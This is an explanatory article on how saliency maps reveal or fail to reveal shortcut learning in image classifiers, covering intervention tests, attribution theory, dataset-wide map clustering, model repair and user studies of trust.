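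The trace may not be a sign of reliance itself. All the relying networks had learned from altered pictures, so the detector could be using any side effect of that training, just as a classifier can use a watermark. The researchers report that their results held up with other training procedures and network designs, which makes some side effects less likely as an explanation but can't rule out those caused by the altered pictures.

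Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. In their test with artificial maps, a map of random noise scored 0.965 in the known-cue comparison, where a perfect map scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two pictures of random noise. The structural similarity index contains small constants that make two nearly uniform patches count as alike, so the score probably depends on how strong the noise is and how the software scales the maps. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one experiment, such as 0.46 and 0.67 for Integrated Gradients on the hands, than to call a score of 0.65 "moderate".

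The detector shows that the information can be there, but it doesn't yet give the engineer a way to use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that most analyses of saliency maps go image by image and assume that people can see the cue, and proposes comparing maps across a whole dataset instead. Cardozo and colleagues' detector doesn't need a visible cue, but they trained it separately for each cue, using networks in which they had planted that cue. An engineer who could do the same for the hospital tag would already suspect the tag, and could paste it onto an X-ray to see whether the diagnosis changed.

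## Testing whether a model relies on a highlighted region

When a saliency map highlights a hospital tag, an engineer can hypothesize that the network's diagnosis depends on the tag, and that the network learned this because tags were more common with one diagnosis in the training images. The engineer can test whether the diagnosis depends on the tag by editing images, but needs the training data to find out why.

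### What each test can confirm

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count the cue in each class of the training data | The data contained an association to learn | Whether the model learned it |
| Remove the cue from images that have it | The output depends on the cue in those images | Whether the edit caused the change in some other way |
| Paste the cue onto images of other classes | The cue can produce the answer without the object | How often it decides the answer on ordinary images |
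| Swap the background | The output depends on something in the surroundings | Which part of the surroundings matters |
| Test on images from another source | The model's performance depends on something about the first source | Which difference between the sources matters |
| Retrain without the association and repeat the edits | The dependence came from the association | Whether the new model relies on another spurious cue |

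For anyone who has the training data, the easiest test is to count how often the highlighted feature appears in each class. In the invented horse collection, this would show that tags are far more common on horse photographs than on others, so a network could classify more accurately by using them. If tags were equally common in every class, a tag by itself would carry no information about the class, and the highlight would need another explanation, such as a suppressor or visual salience.

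A single negative result doesn't show that the model ignores the highlighted region. Suppose the "horse" score is the smaller of *animal* and *tag*. Pasting a tag onto a car then doesn't change the score, because there is no animal, but removing the tag from a horse photograph reduces the score to 0. Removal can also miss a cue if a photograph has two tags and either is enough to produce the same score, because removing only one leaves the score unchanged. Good results at another hospital don't rule out reliance on a cue either, because its X-rays may contain the same cue, such as the tubes used to treat collapsed lungs.

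### A worked example with 200 photographs

Suppose an auditor collects 100 horse photographs with a tag and 100 car photographs without one, and a classifier labels all 200 correctly. She then edits the photographs using the tag and a plain grey patch of the same size.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Cover the tag on the horse photographs with the patch | 38 of 100 are no longer "horse" |
| Put the patch in the opposite corner and leave the tag visible | 5 of 100 are no longer "horse" |
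| Paste the tag onto the car photographs | 27 of 100 become "horse" |
| Paste the patch onto the car photographs | 2 of 100 become "horse" |

The auditor needs the control because she chose photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. An edit could only make the results worse, and any disturbance would probably cause a few errors, so the tag probably doesn't account for all 38 errors on the horse photographs. Subtracting the control's five errors leaves an effect of about 33 photographs in 100. For the cars, the same subtraction leaves 25.

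Each horse photograph received both edits, so she can also compare the two results for each photograph. Suppose four of the five photographs that failed with the patch in the opposite corner also failed with the tag covered. Then 34 photographs failed only with the tag covered, and one failed only with the patch in the opposite corner. If the patch's position made no difference, each of these 35 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about twice in a billion experiments.

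The model may also rely on the tag in the 62 horse photographs that kept their label. According to the earlier calculation of the tag's effect, removing it lowers the odds of "horse" just as much when the horse is in plain view, but the label stays the same. The auditor should therefore record the change in log odds for every photograph as well as the number of changed labels.

The results don't show which property of the tag matters. The grey patch had little effect, so a small rectangle alone isn't enough, but the classifier might respond to any pale rectangle or to any lettering. Pasting a blank tag and a tag with different words would test these possibilities. The figure of 33 in 100 also applies only to horse photographs with a tag. If a fifth of all horse photographs have one, the classifier's answer depends on the tag in roughly 7 in 100 of all horse photographs.

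### When the edit itself changes the answer

A grey patch can affect the output by making the image unlike anything in the training data. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which small squares covered an eighth of each image. For a ResNet-50 that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, covering the squares that the researchers' method had marked as important for the task lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, while covering randomly chosen squares lowered it by 3.6 points. Scattered squares add many sharp edges, which may have disturbed the network more than the loss of what they covered. The researchers warn that masking can shift images away from the training distribution and don't treat these tests as conclusive.

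A control of the same size and shape, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays, removes part of this problem. The control works less well if the edit disrupts the image more in one place than in another. For example, a patch across the horse's head hides evidence that a patch in the sky would leave visible.

Inpainting replaces the cue with plausible content, for example by continuing the grass where the tag was. In the horse collection, the result would be ordinary, since most horse photographs have no tag. If every horse photograph had a tag, even a perfect edit would produce an image unlike any in the training data, a horse without a tag. Inpainting can also leave traces or add something that changes the evidence for the label, so the auditor should inpaint a control region too. Blurring is simpler, but Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local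 Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that such simple edits often perform poorly with large modern image models.

Researchers can train a new network with the same patch over the tag's corner in training images of every class, so that the patch is no longer unfamiliar input. If the new network is less accurate than the original, the corner held information that the rest of the picture couldn't replace. If it is just as accurate, the original may still have relied on the tag, because the new network could have learned to use other features instead. Accuracy also varies with a network's random starting point, so the comparison needs several networks trained with the patch and several trained without it.

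### What the theorem on feature attribution requires

All of this takes more work than looking at a map. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues explains why, for some popular methods, the map can't take the place of the test. Take one image and one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel. The user wants to know whether the output stays constant when the brightness changes by up to $\delta$, or whether it changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. The user may apply any decision rule to the map, including a random one, but may not run the model. The theorem has these conditions:

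- The saliency method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are.
- The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than the range in question, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that interval but outside the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It includes every model that shows one of the two behaviours within the range and continues outside it as a continuous function made of two linear pieces. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

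Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that depend on the feature, that the rule reports the dependence. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that don't depend on it, that the rule reports none. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of ½. For any attribution score and any behaviour within the range, the proof constructs a model that has both. For instance, two models can both output 0 when the region is black and 1 at its actual brightness, but around that brightness one model's output is flat and the other's is still rising. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the region a score of 1 in both models, so no rule that uses only the score can tell them apart.

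The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, and training might seldom produce the worst ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients identified the pixels the output was sensitive to about as well as guessing would, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, the experiments changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. A whole watermark is a much larger change, so the experiments don't show that maps are equally uninformative about watermarks.

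The plain gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes, but removing a tag is not a small change. Another difficulty is that a strong spurious cue is likely to be correlated with features of the object it accompanies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together.

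Running the model avoids the limit. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that tries $n$ random values of the feature. It never reports a dependence that isn't there, and if the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each trial has a 40 per cent chance of finding the dependence, and five trials have a 92 per cent chance. If ten pixels can change in any combination, reaching a similar probability takes roughly 20,000 trials. An auditor with a specific change in mind needs far fewer runs. Checking only what happens when the tag is removed takes two per photograph.

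### Sorting the maps of a whole class

Intervention tests need a suspected cue. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, looks for suspects by sorting the maps of a whole class. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores in each cell.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. The number of these neighbours is the logarithm of the number of images.
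4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to other groups.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what the maps in each one have in common.

The search for groups uses a matrix $W$, which contains a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for each other pair. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map, then

$$L = D - W$$

is called the graph Laplacian. The number of its eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, four maps that form two linked pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Two of the eigenvalues are still close to zero, and the large gap after them indicates two groups. SpRAy uses a normalised version of this matrix, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

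For horses, the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector classifier's maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The eigenvalues of the neural network's maps and of the photographs themselves each indicated a single group. The groups in the Fisher vector classifier's maps therefore reflected differences in how it scored the photographs. Someone sorting the photographs by appearance would probably have missed these differences.

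### The padding around the aeroplanes

The researchers missed the aeroplane padding when they inspected the maps by eye. It first showed up as unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues of the neural network's maps. One small group of maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image.

The edges came from the software that prepared the photographs. The network accepted only square images, so the software shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by copying the pixels at the border. It then kept only the central 227 by 227 pixels. For a photograph in the common 4:3 format, this leaves artificial strips about 17 pixels high at the top and bottom, which look like more sky when the photograph shows an aeroplane in flight.

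Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this cue by making the images square in other ways. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

These drops alone are weak evidence, because the network had trained on copied borders and might do worse with any unfamiliar padding. In photographs of other things, sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. This is more convincing, because unfamiliarity can't easily explain why one colour favours one class. Strips at the top and bottom also had a larger effect than strips at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned the cue from aeroplanes against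 the sky.

The network didn't depend mainly on the padding, and most of the relevance for aeroplanes fell on the aeroplanes. But the researchers expect that the network could raise many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

### Larger collections and named parts

A person can look through the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč et al., 2019) therefore ranks the classes by how well their maps separate into groups. "Laptop" came first, because it contains computer-generated pictures of laptops in identical poses, and "sliding door" came last. An auditor can start with the highest-ranked classes, but she still has to check whether the unusual group involves a spurious cue.

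SpRAy compares maps position by position, so the same cue in different places can end up in different groups, as the horse tag did. Anders and colleagues propose a similarity measure that does not depend on position or rotation.

Hinns and Martens instead group the scores by what is in the picture. A segmentation program outlines named parts, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and their segment attribution table lists the average score of the pixels in each part. Averaging the tables over many images shows which parts usually score highest, even if their positions vary from image to image.

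To test this, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra photographs. They tested every network on the same watermarked photographs. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once it appeared on 15 per cent of the training zebras, while accuracy remained fairly stable up to 25 per cent. Visual salience can't explain the difference between the networks, since the test photographs were the same.

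This comparison used accuracy, which misses a watermark's effect when it changes a network's scores but not its answers. Measuring the change in the scores might have revealed the cue just as early. The method also depended on the researchers including "watermark" in the list of parts for the segmentation program to find. A cue missing from the list, or one with no outline, such as a blur, would not get its own row.

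### Comparing the model with a balanced one

OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, requires a label for the attribute that the auditor suspects, such as the person's sex, but not a visible cue. It also requires three networks. The first is the network under audit, the second learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the classes, and the third learns to predict the attribute.

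OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes the median rank of each region over all the test images. It then asks whether the audited network ($T$) and the attribute network ($A$) rank the regions alike even after allowing for the balanced network ($B$). The measure is a partial correlation:

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}.$$

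Suppose the rankings of $T$ and $A$ correlate at 0.8, but each correlates at 0.9 with the ranking of $B$. The partial correlation is then (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. All three networks favour the same regions, perhaps because faces are in the middle of the picture, and this accounts for the apparent agreement between $T$ and $A$.

In one experiment, the audited networks learned to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the network and the way of dividing the image. As the researchers added more people from the two smaller groups to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. For chest X-rays with a similar imbalance between the sexes, the correlation fell towards zero.

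The experiments also indicate that a network can contain information about an attribute without using it much for the task. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the internal activity of either ResNet-50, with an AUC of 0.98 for the one trained on unbalanced faces and 0.97 for the balanced one. Yet the balanced network's accuracy on its worst group was much higher than the unbalanced network's.

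OSCAR's evidence is still a correlation between maps. The images must be roughly aligned so that each region shows the same thing in every image, and a cue that matters only in some images can disappear in the median. Achara and colleagues address the second problem by comparing the three networks separately for each image and then grouping images with similar patterns. In one group of faces, the ten most typical images included nine men and eight blond people, and the audited network misclassified nine of the ten. An auditor with gender labels could have found this weakness by comparing accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The maps also give some indication of where the cue is, although a region can also count as evidence because two networks both rank it unusually low.

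### Repairing a model and checking the repair

Once an intervention test has confirmed that the model relies on a cue, developers can remove the cue from the training data or break its association with the label. In the horse example, they could crop out the tags or paste them equally often onto photographs of every class. Cropping may not be enough, because the tagged photographs came from a single horse-themed archive and may share other features, such as show-jumping hurdles. Removing the metal token from the hospital X-rays would have had the same weakness.

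Anders and colleagues report that systematically cleaning ImageNet significantly reduced Clever Hans behaviour. But removing a useful association can lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, as Xiao and colleagues found when they swapped backgrounds at random.

Researchers can also adjust a trained network. OSCAR weakened the internal signals from regions it had linked to gender and strengthened those from regions it had linked to hair colour. For ResNet-50, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21 to 75 per cent, while making the same adjustments in random places left it at 21 per cent on average. For InceptionV3, accuracy in that group rose from 17 to 38 per cent. On chest X-rays, the method made one network slightly better and the other slightly worse, perhaps because the relevant signs weren't always in the same place.

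Developers can also penalise importance on the unwanted region $M$ during training:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\sum_{p\in M}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}\right)^2.$$

The added term grows with the gradient of the class score $S$ at the tag's pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The map will probably look better after training, because training directly rewards a dark tag, but the network may still use the tag. Suppose the tag has strength $t = 2$ and the network adds 3 × min($t$, 1) to the "horse" score. The gradient at $t = 2$ is zero, so the penalty is zero and the tag is dark in the map, but removing the tag still lowers the score by 3.

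Penalising Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores instead doesn't solve the problem in general. Bilodeau and colleagues' construction also works for a score of zero, so a feature with no importance in the map can still affect the output arbitrarily. With Grad-CAM, a network might move the information to neighbouring cells. Akter and colleagues' tumour maps likewise improved without a clear gain in faithfulness.

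*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* recommends retraining and repeating the audit until the correlation falls below a chosen threshold, and also running ordinary tests on new data. The auditor should also repeat the edits after retraining. Suppose the classifier now misclassifies six of her 100 horse photographs when the patch covers the tag and five when it covers the opposite corner. The classifier then no longer relies on the tag to recognise these horses. It may now rely on the hurdles instead, which she could check with photographs of horses in open fields.

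## What people conclude from saliency maps

Editing images and retraining networks take time, data and access to the model. A doctor or a buyer may have only the map to decide whether to trust the model. Researchers have tested how well people make this decision, starting with an experiment on huskies and wolves that most later work cites.

### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, deliberately built a badly flawed classifier to see whether people would notice the flaw. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the first layers of Inception, a pretrained Google network, and trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) on the output. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if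 not, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no maps. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

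| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample was small, but the second row is impressive. If nobody who had named snow dropped the idea, 13 students changed their answers, all towards naming snow. If changes in either direction were equally likely, this would happen about once in 8,000 experiments. But the students also saw the same photographs a second time, and no other group looked twice without maps, so some of the 13 might have noticed the snow without the maps' help.

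The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the students never judged a sound classifier. The maps may have made them better at judging classifiers or just more suspicious of any classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the snowy scenes themselves, and a linear classifier learned the association between snow and wolves from features supplied by Inception. Later papers often retell the experiment as an accidental discovery. The instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe a model whose training images of wolves "happened to include snowy scenes". Adebayo and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that an Inception-V3 model relied on snow. Because the experimenters knew about the snow from the start, the experiment doesn't show that maps can uncover a cue nobody expected. The linear classifier's reliance on snow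 also isn't evidence that networks trained on large collections mistake snow for wolves.

### A larger study, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues measured how maps respond to planted cues and also tested 200 people, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 97 had some familiarity with the subject and 52 had none. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some normal and others reliant on a planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other.

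Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for concepts, and the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the researchers report a statistically significant result:

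| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training pictures | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the flawed networks a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave them a 3. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because none led participants to conclusively reject the flawed networks.

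This conclusion is too strong if "effective" means that the maps made any difference. Unwarned participants rated the normal networks one point higher than the flawed ones when they saw SmoothGrad maps, but rated both the same when they saw only predictions. The influential training pictures lowered both ratings to 3, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart. But clear rejection is the right standard for an engineer deciding whether a hospital should use a network, because a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, would probably not stop anyone from using it.

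A one-point difference in median ratings is also weak evidence in either direction. Participants who had been warned and saw only predictions rated the flawed networks higher than the normal ones, which no theory of explanations would predict.

The warning didn't improve the ratings of people who saw SmoothGrad maps. Their medians were still 4 and 3, and the result for the flawed networks was no longer significant. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV gave the flawed networks a median below the middle of the scale. A named concept with a high score is probably easier to recognise as suspicious than a few bright pixels.

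### Why the two studies differ

Snow is large, familiar and easy to name. LIME also marks whole patches of the photograph, so a student can recognise the snow in them, while SmoothGrad scores single pixels, which are harder to recognise as part of something. The cues that Adebayo and colleagues planted included a blurred background, which people may not notice even when a map marks the right area.

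The choice of photographs also made the snow easier to find. The classifier's answer matched the presence or absence of snow in all ten, including the two it got wrong. A careful student could therefore work out the rule without a map, and 12 of the 27 did mention snow or the background. In the dog experiment, the planted cue belonged to only one of ten breeds, so most ordinary photographs would not contain it.

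The students also had more reason to be suspicious. They had studied machine learning, and Ribeiro and colleagues asked them how the algorithm told the animals apart, which prompts people to look for a simple rule. Adebayo and colleagues instead asked their participants for a recommendation, and a quarter of those participants had no familiarity with machine learning.

Finally, the two studies measured distrust differently. Someone who rates a network 3 out of 5 might well answer "no" when asked whether they trust it, so the difference in questions may explain part of the apparent conflict between the studies.

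### Clinicians with a biased model

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model has to judge both the patient and the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

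Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted bones, which indicate a patient's age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these maps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

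Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased models, three for each patient, so a drop of 11.3 points means about one more error each. Most of the drop was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly cleared. The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients didn't have.

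The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have undone almost two thirds of the damage or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw the maps still did clearly worse than they had without AI. There is little sign that the maps helped with the standard model either, since the two intervals overlap widely.

Several things could explain why the clinicians didn't act on the highlighted bones. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 per cent of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They might also have taken a bright collarbone for imprecision in the heatmap. The survey was online, and the participants were younger than average, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently.

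The results also fit automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. It affects specialists too. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays.

Maps can add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions and 88.5 per cent with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, and if every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to seven correct readings out of 875.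 The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

### Predicting what a model will do

If people understand how a model works, they should be able to predict its answers to new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise an object in a photograph. The participants first studied similar photographs, some with LRP maps, and half of the participants also saw the network's scores. The maps drew attention to the features they highlighted and helped people learn about some of them, but participants were still generally poor at predicting the network's answers.

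A larger series of experiments, first published in 2022 and described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), had 1,150 participants. After studying five examples, each person predicted a classifier's output for seven new images. Some saw saliency maps with the examples, some saw no maps, and a third group saw maps that marked only visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. The third group's predictions were worse than those of people who saw no maps, so a convincing but uninformative map can be worse than no map.

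Müller (2024) explains in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* how the results of that series depended on the task. Real maps helped people predict the answers of a biased classifier and of one that distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help people predict which of two similar kinds of fox a classifier would choose. For the foxes, a map could show where the evidence was, but the evidence was in much the same place for both answers.

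Müller reviewed 68 user studies. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found a negative effect. These numbers overlap because one study can report several outcomes. They also don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. The review also found that the person's task mattered more than the choice of saliency method. Maps helped most when people had to judge the model, and rarely helped when they had to judge the image.

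HIVE (2022), one of the reviewed studies, tested whether saliency maps help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. According to Müller, the maps increased people's stated trust in the AI but didn't improve the joint performance of people and AI. The maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions, and people accepted wrong predictions that came with a map.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found a different effect. Across 631 participants and 94,582 judgements, people who saw maps were less likely to predict that the classifier was right and detected more of its errors. People often assume that a classifier will classify an image correctly if they find it easy themselves, and a strange map can correct that assumption.

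Someone who doubts more predictions after seeing saliency maps will also doubt more of the correct ones. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and a person without maps doubts 4 of the correct predictions and 6 of the wrong ones. With maps, she doubts 12 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. She catches four more errors, but she judges the classifier correctly on only 78 images instead of 82. If an experiment counted only the errors people catch, this would look like an improvement.

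### Misplaced trust and misplaced rejection

People may wrongly trust a model because its saliency map highlights the object, or wrongly reject one because the map highlights the background.

Müller describes several experiments in which people made the first error. When maps highlighted informative areas, people tended to infer that the AI was right. In one study, well-placed, easily interpreted maps led participants to agree with the AI whether it was right or not. In another, maps made people worse at recognising unfamiliar animals in images designed to fool the AI, probably because the maps encouraged them to accept its wrong answers. A map that highlights the object also doesn't rule out a spurious cue on the object itself, such as the colour of a cat's fur in Google PAIR's demonstration.

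Researchers have studied the second error much less. None of the experiments described so far gave people a model that made good use of context and measured whether the map led them to reject it. Some indirect evidence suggests that it could. Müller cites an experiment in which maps helped people recognise that an AI relied on an artefact in the data, but were less useful for recognising that it didn't. An engineer who uses saliency maps to review sound models will probably reject some of them.

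Some instructions even encourage people to reject features that a classifier could reasonably use. In the user study from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, participants help repair two image classifiers, including PIP-Net, which bases its answers on visual concepts that people can inspect as image patches. Participants are told to mark concepts that "do not focus on the correct object". Anyone following this rule would remove the water under a boat and the rural road behind a wildlife warning sign, even if the classifier will only be used in a harbour or on German roads.

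The two errors also have different consequences. A hospital that wrongly trusts a model may harm patients before anyone notices, while one that rejects a good model misses out on better diagnoses, possibly without anyone ever finding out.

### Comparing the map with one's own

The position of the highlight may persuade people so easily because, as *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes, they compare a map with the one they would have drawn themselves. To test this, the researchers used 89 photographs, each with its true label and a plausible alternative. One set of participants outlined the regions they considered important for each label, and the average of these outlines served as the map that people would expect for that label. Other participants guessed which label the AI had chosen, with or without a saliency map.

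The idea can be put in terms of odds. Suppose someone sees a husky in snow and is 90 per cent sure that the classifier will answer "husky". The map then highlights the snow, and she thinks such a map is six times as likely with the answer "wolf" as with "husky". Her odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{husky}\mid\text{map})}{P(\text{wolf}\mid\text{map})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{6}=1.5,$$

which is a probability of 60 per cent. If the map highlights the animal instead, and she thinks that is six times as likely with "husky", the odds rise to 54 and the probability to 98 per cent.

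This reasoning is sound only if the method produces different maps for the two answers. If it highlights the animal whatever the classifier predicts, as in Rudin's husky and flute example, the map contains no information about the answer. The correct factor is then 1, and her confidence should stay at 90 per cent instead of rising to 98. The same comparison leads to mistaken rejection when someone who would have outlined only the boat sees a map that highlights the water.

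Expectations also affect what people learn from a classifier's successes and failures. According to Müller, people tend to assume that the features highlighted for correct predictions are relevant and those highlighted for incorrect predictions are not. But when the flawed classifier labels a wolf photograph correctly, it does so because of the snow, which is not a good reason to call the animal a wolf.

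### Asking people whether they trust a map

Some studies measure trust without checking whether it is deserved. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated gradient maps for 20 small images, with one map per image from each of three differently trained networks. The students rated how far they agreed that the map contained enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it. The researchers hid which network had produced each map and randomised the order, so the ratings are a fair comparison of people's impressions of the maps, but there were no correct answers to check them against.

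High ratings from professionals have the same limitation. The clinical review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM maps understandable and trustworthy, but the survey didn't test whether the maps improved their decisions. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* argues that the goal should be calibration, meaning people trust a system as much as it deserves. Measuring calibration requires both good and bad models, as in the dog experiment, or both right and wrong predictions.

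### Maps as a debugging aid

Developers have a better case for using saliency maps than clinicians do. In Müller's review, the most consistent evidence of benefit is for finding bugs and biases. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test hypotheses about which features a model used. In experiments, people who saw maps were more likely to report that a model relied on a biased feature and to predict the mistakes it caused.

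Ribeiro and colleagues found that explanations helped people choose between two text classifiers in a related experiment, where the explanations highlighted words instead of pixels. Both classifiers were trained to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first used email headers and other accidental features, many of which the researchers had removed from the second classifier's training data. The first was more accurate on the usual test set (94.0 against 88.6 per cent) but much less accurate on new web pages (57.3 against 69.0 per cent). Most of the crowd workers who saw explanations chose the second classifier for real-world use, although it had the lower score on the usual test set.

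In a second experiment, other crowd workers used explanations from the worse classifier to mark words it should ignore. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifier did much better on the new web pages. The three rounds took each sequence of workers about 11 minutes in total. The workers knew nothing about machine learning, but they could read the words and judge whether they had anything to do with religion, whereas highlighted pixels aren't labeled with what they represent.

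The choice of method can matter for images too. Müller cites an experiment in which people had to say whether a model relied on an artefact. Grad-CAM maps helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance. In an earlier experiment by Been Kim and colleagues (2018), people could not always tell from the maps whether a network was using the picture itself or a caption printed on it.

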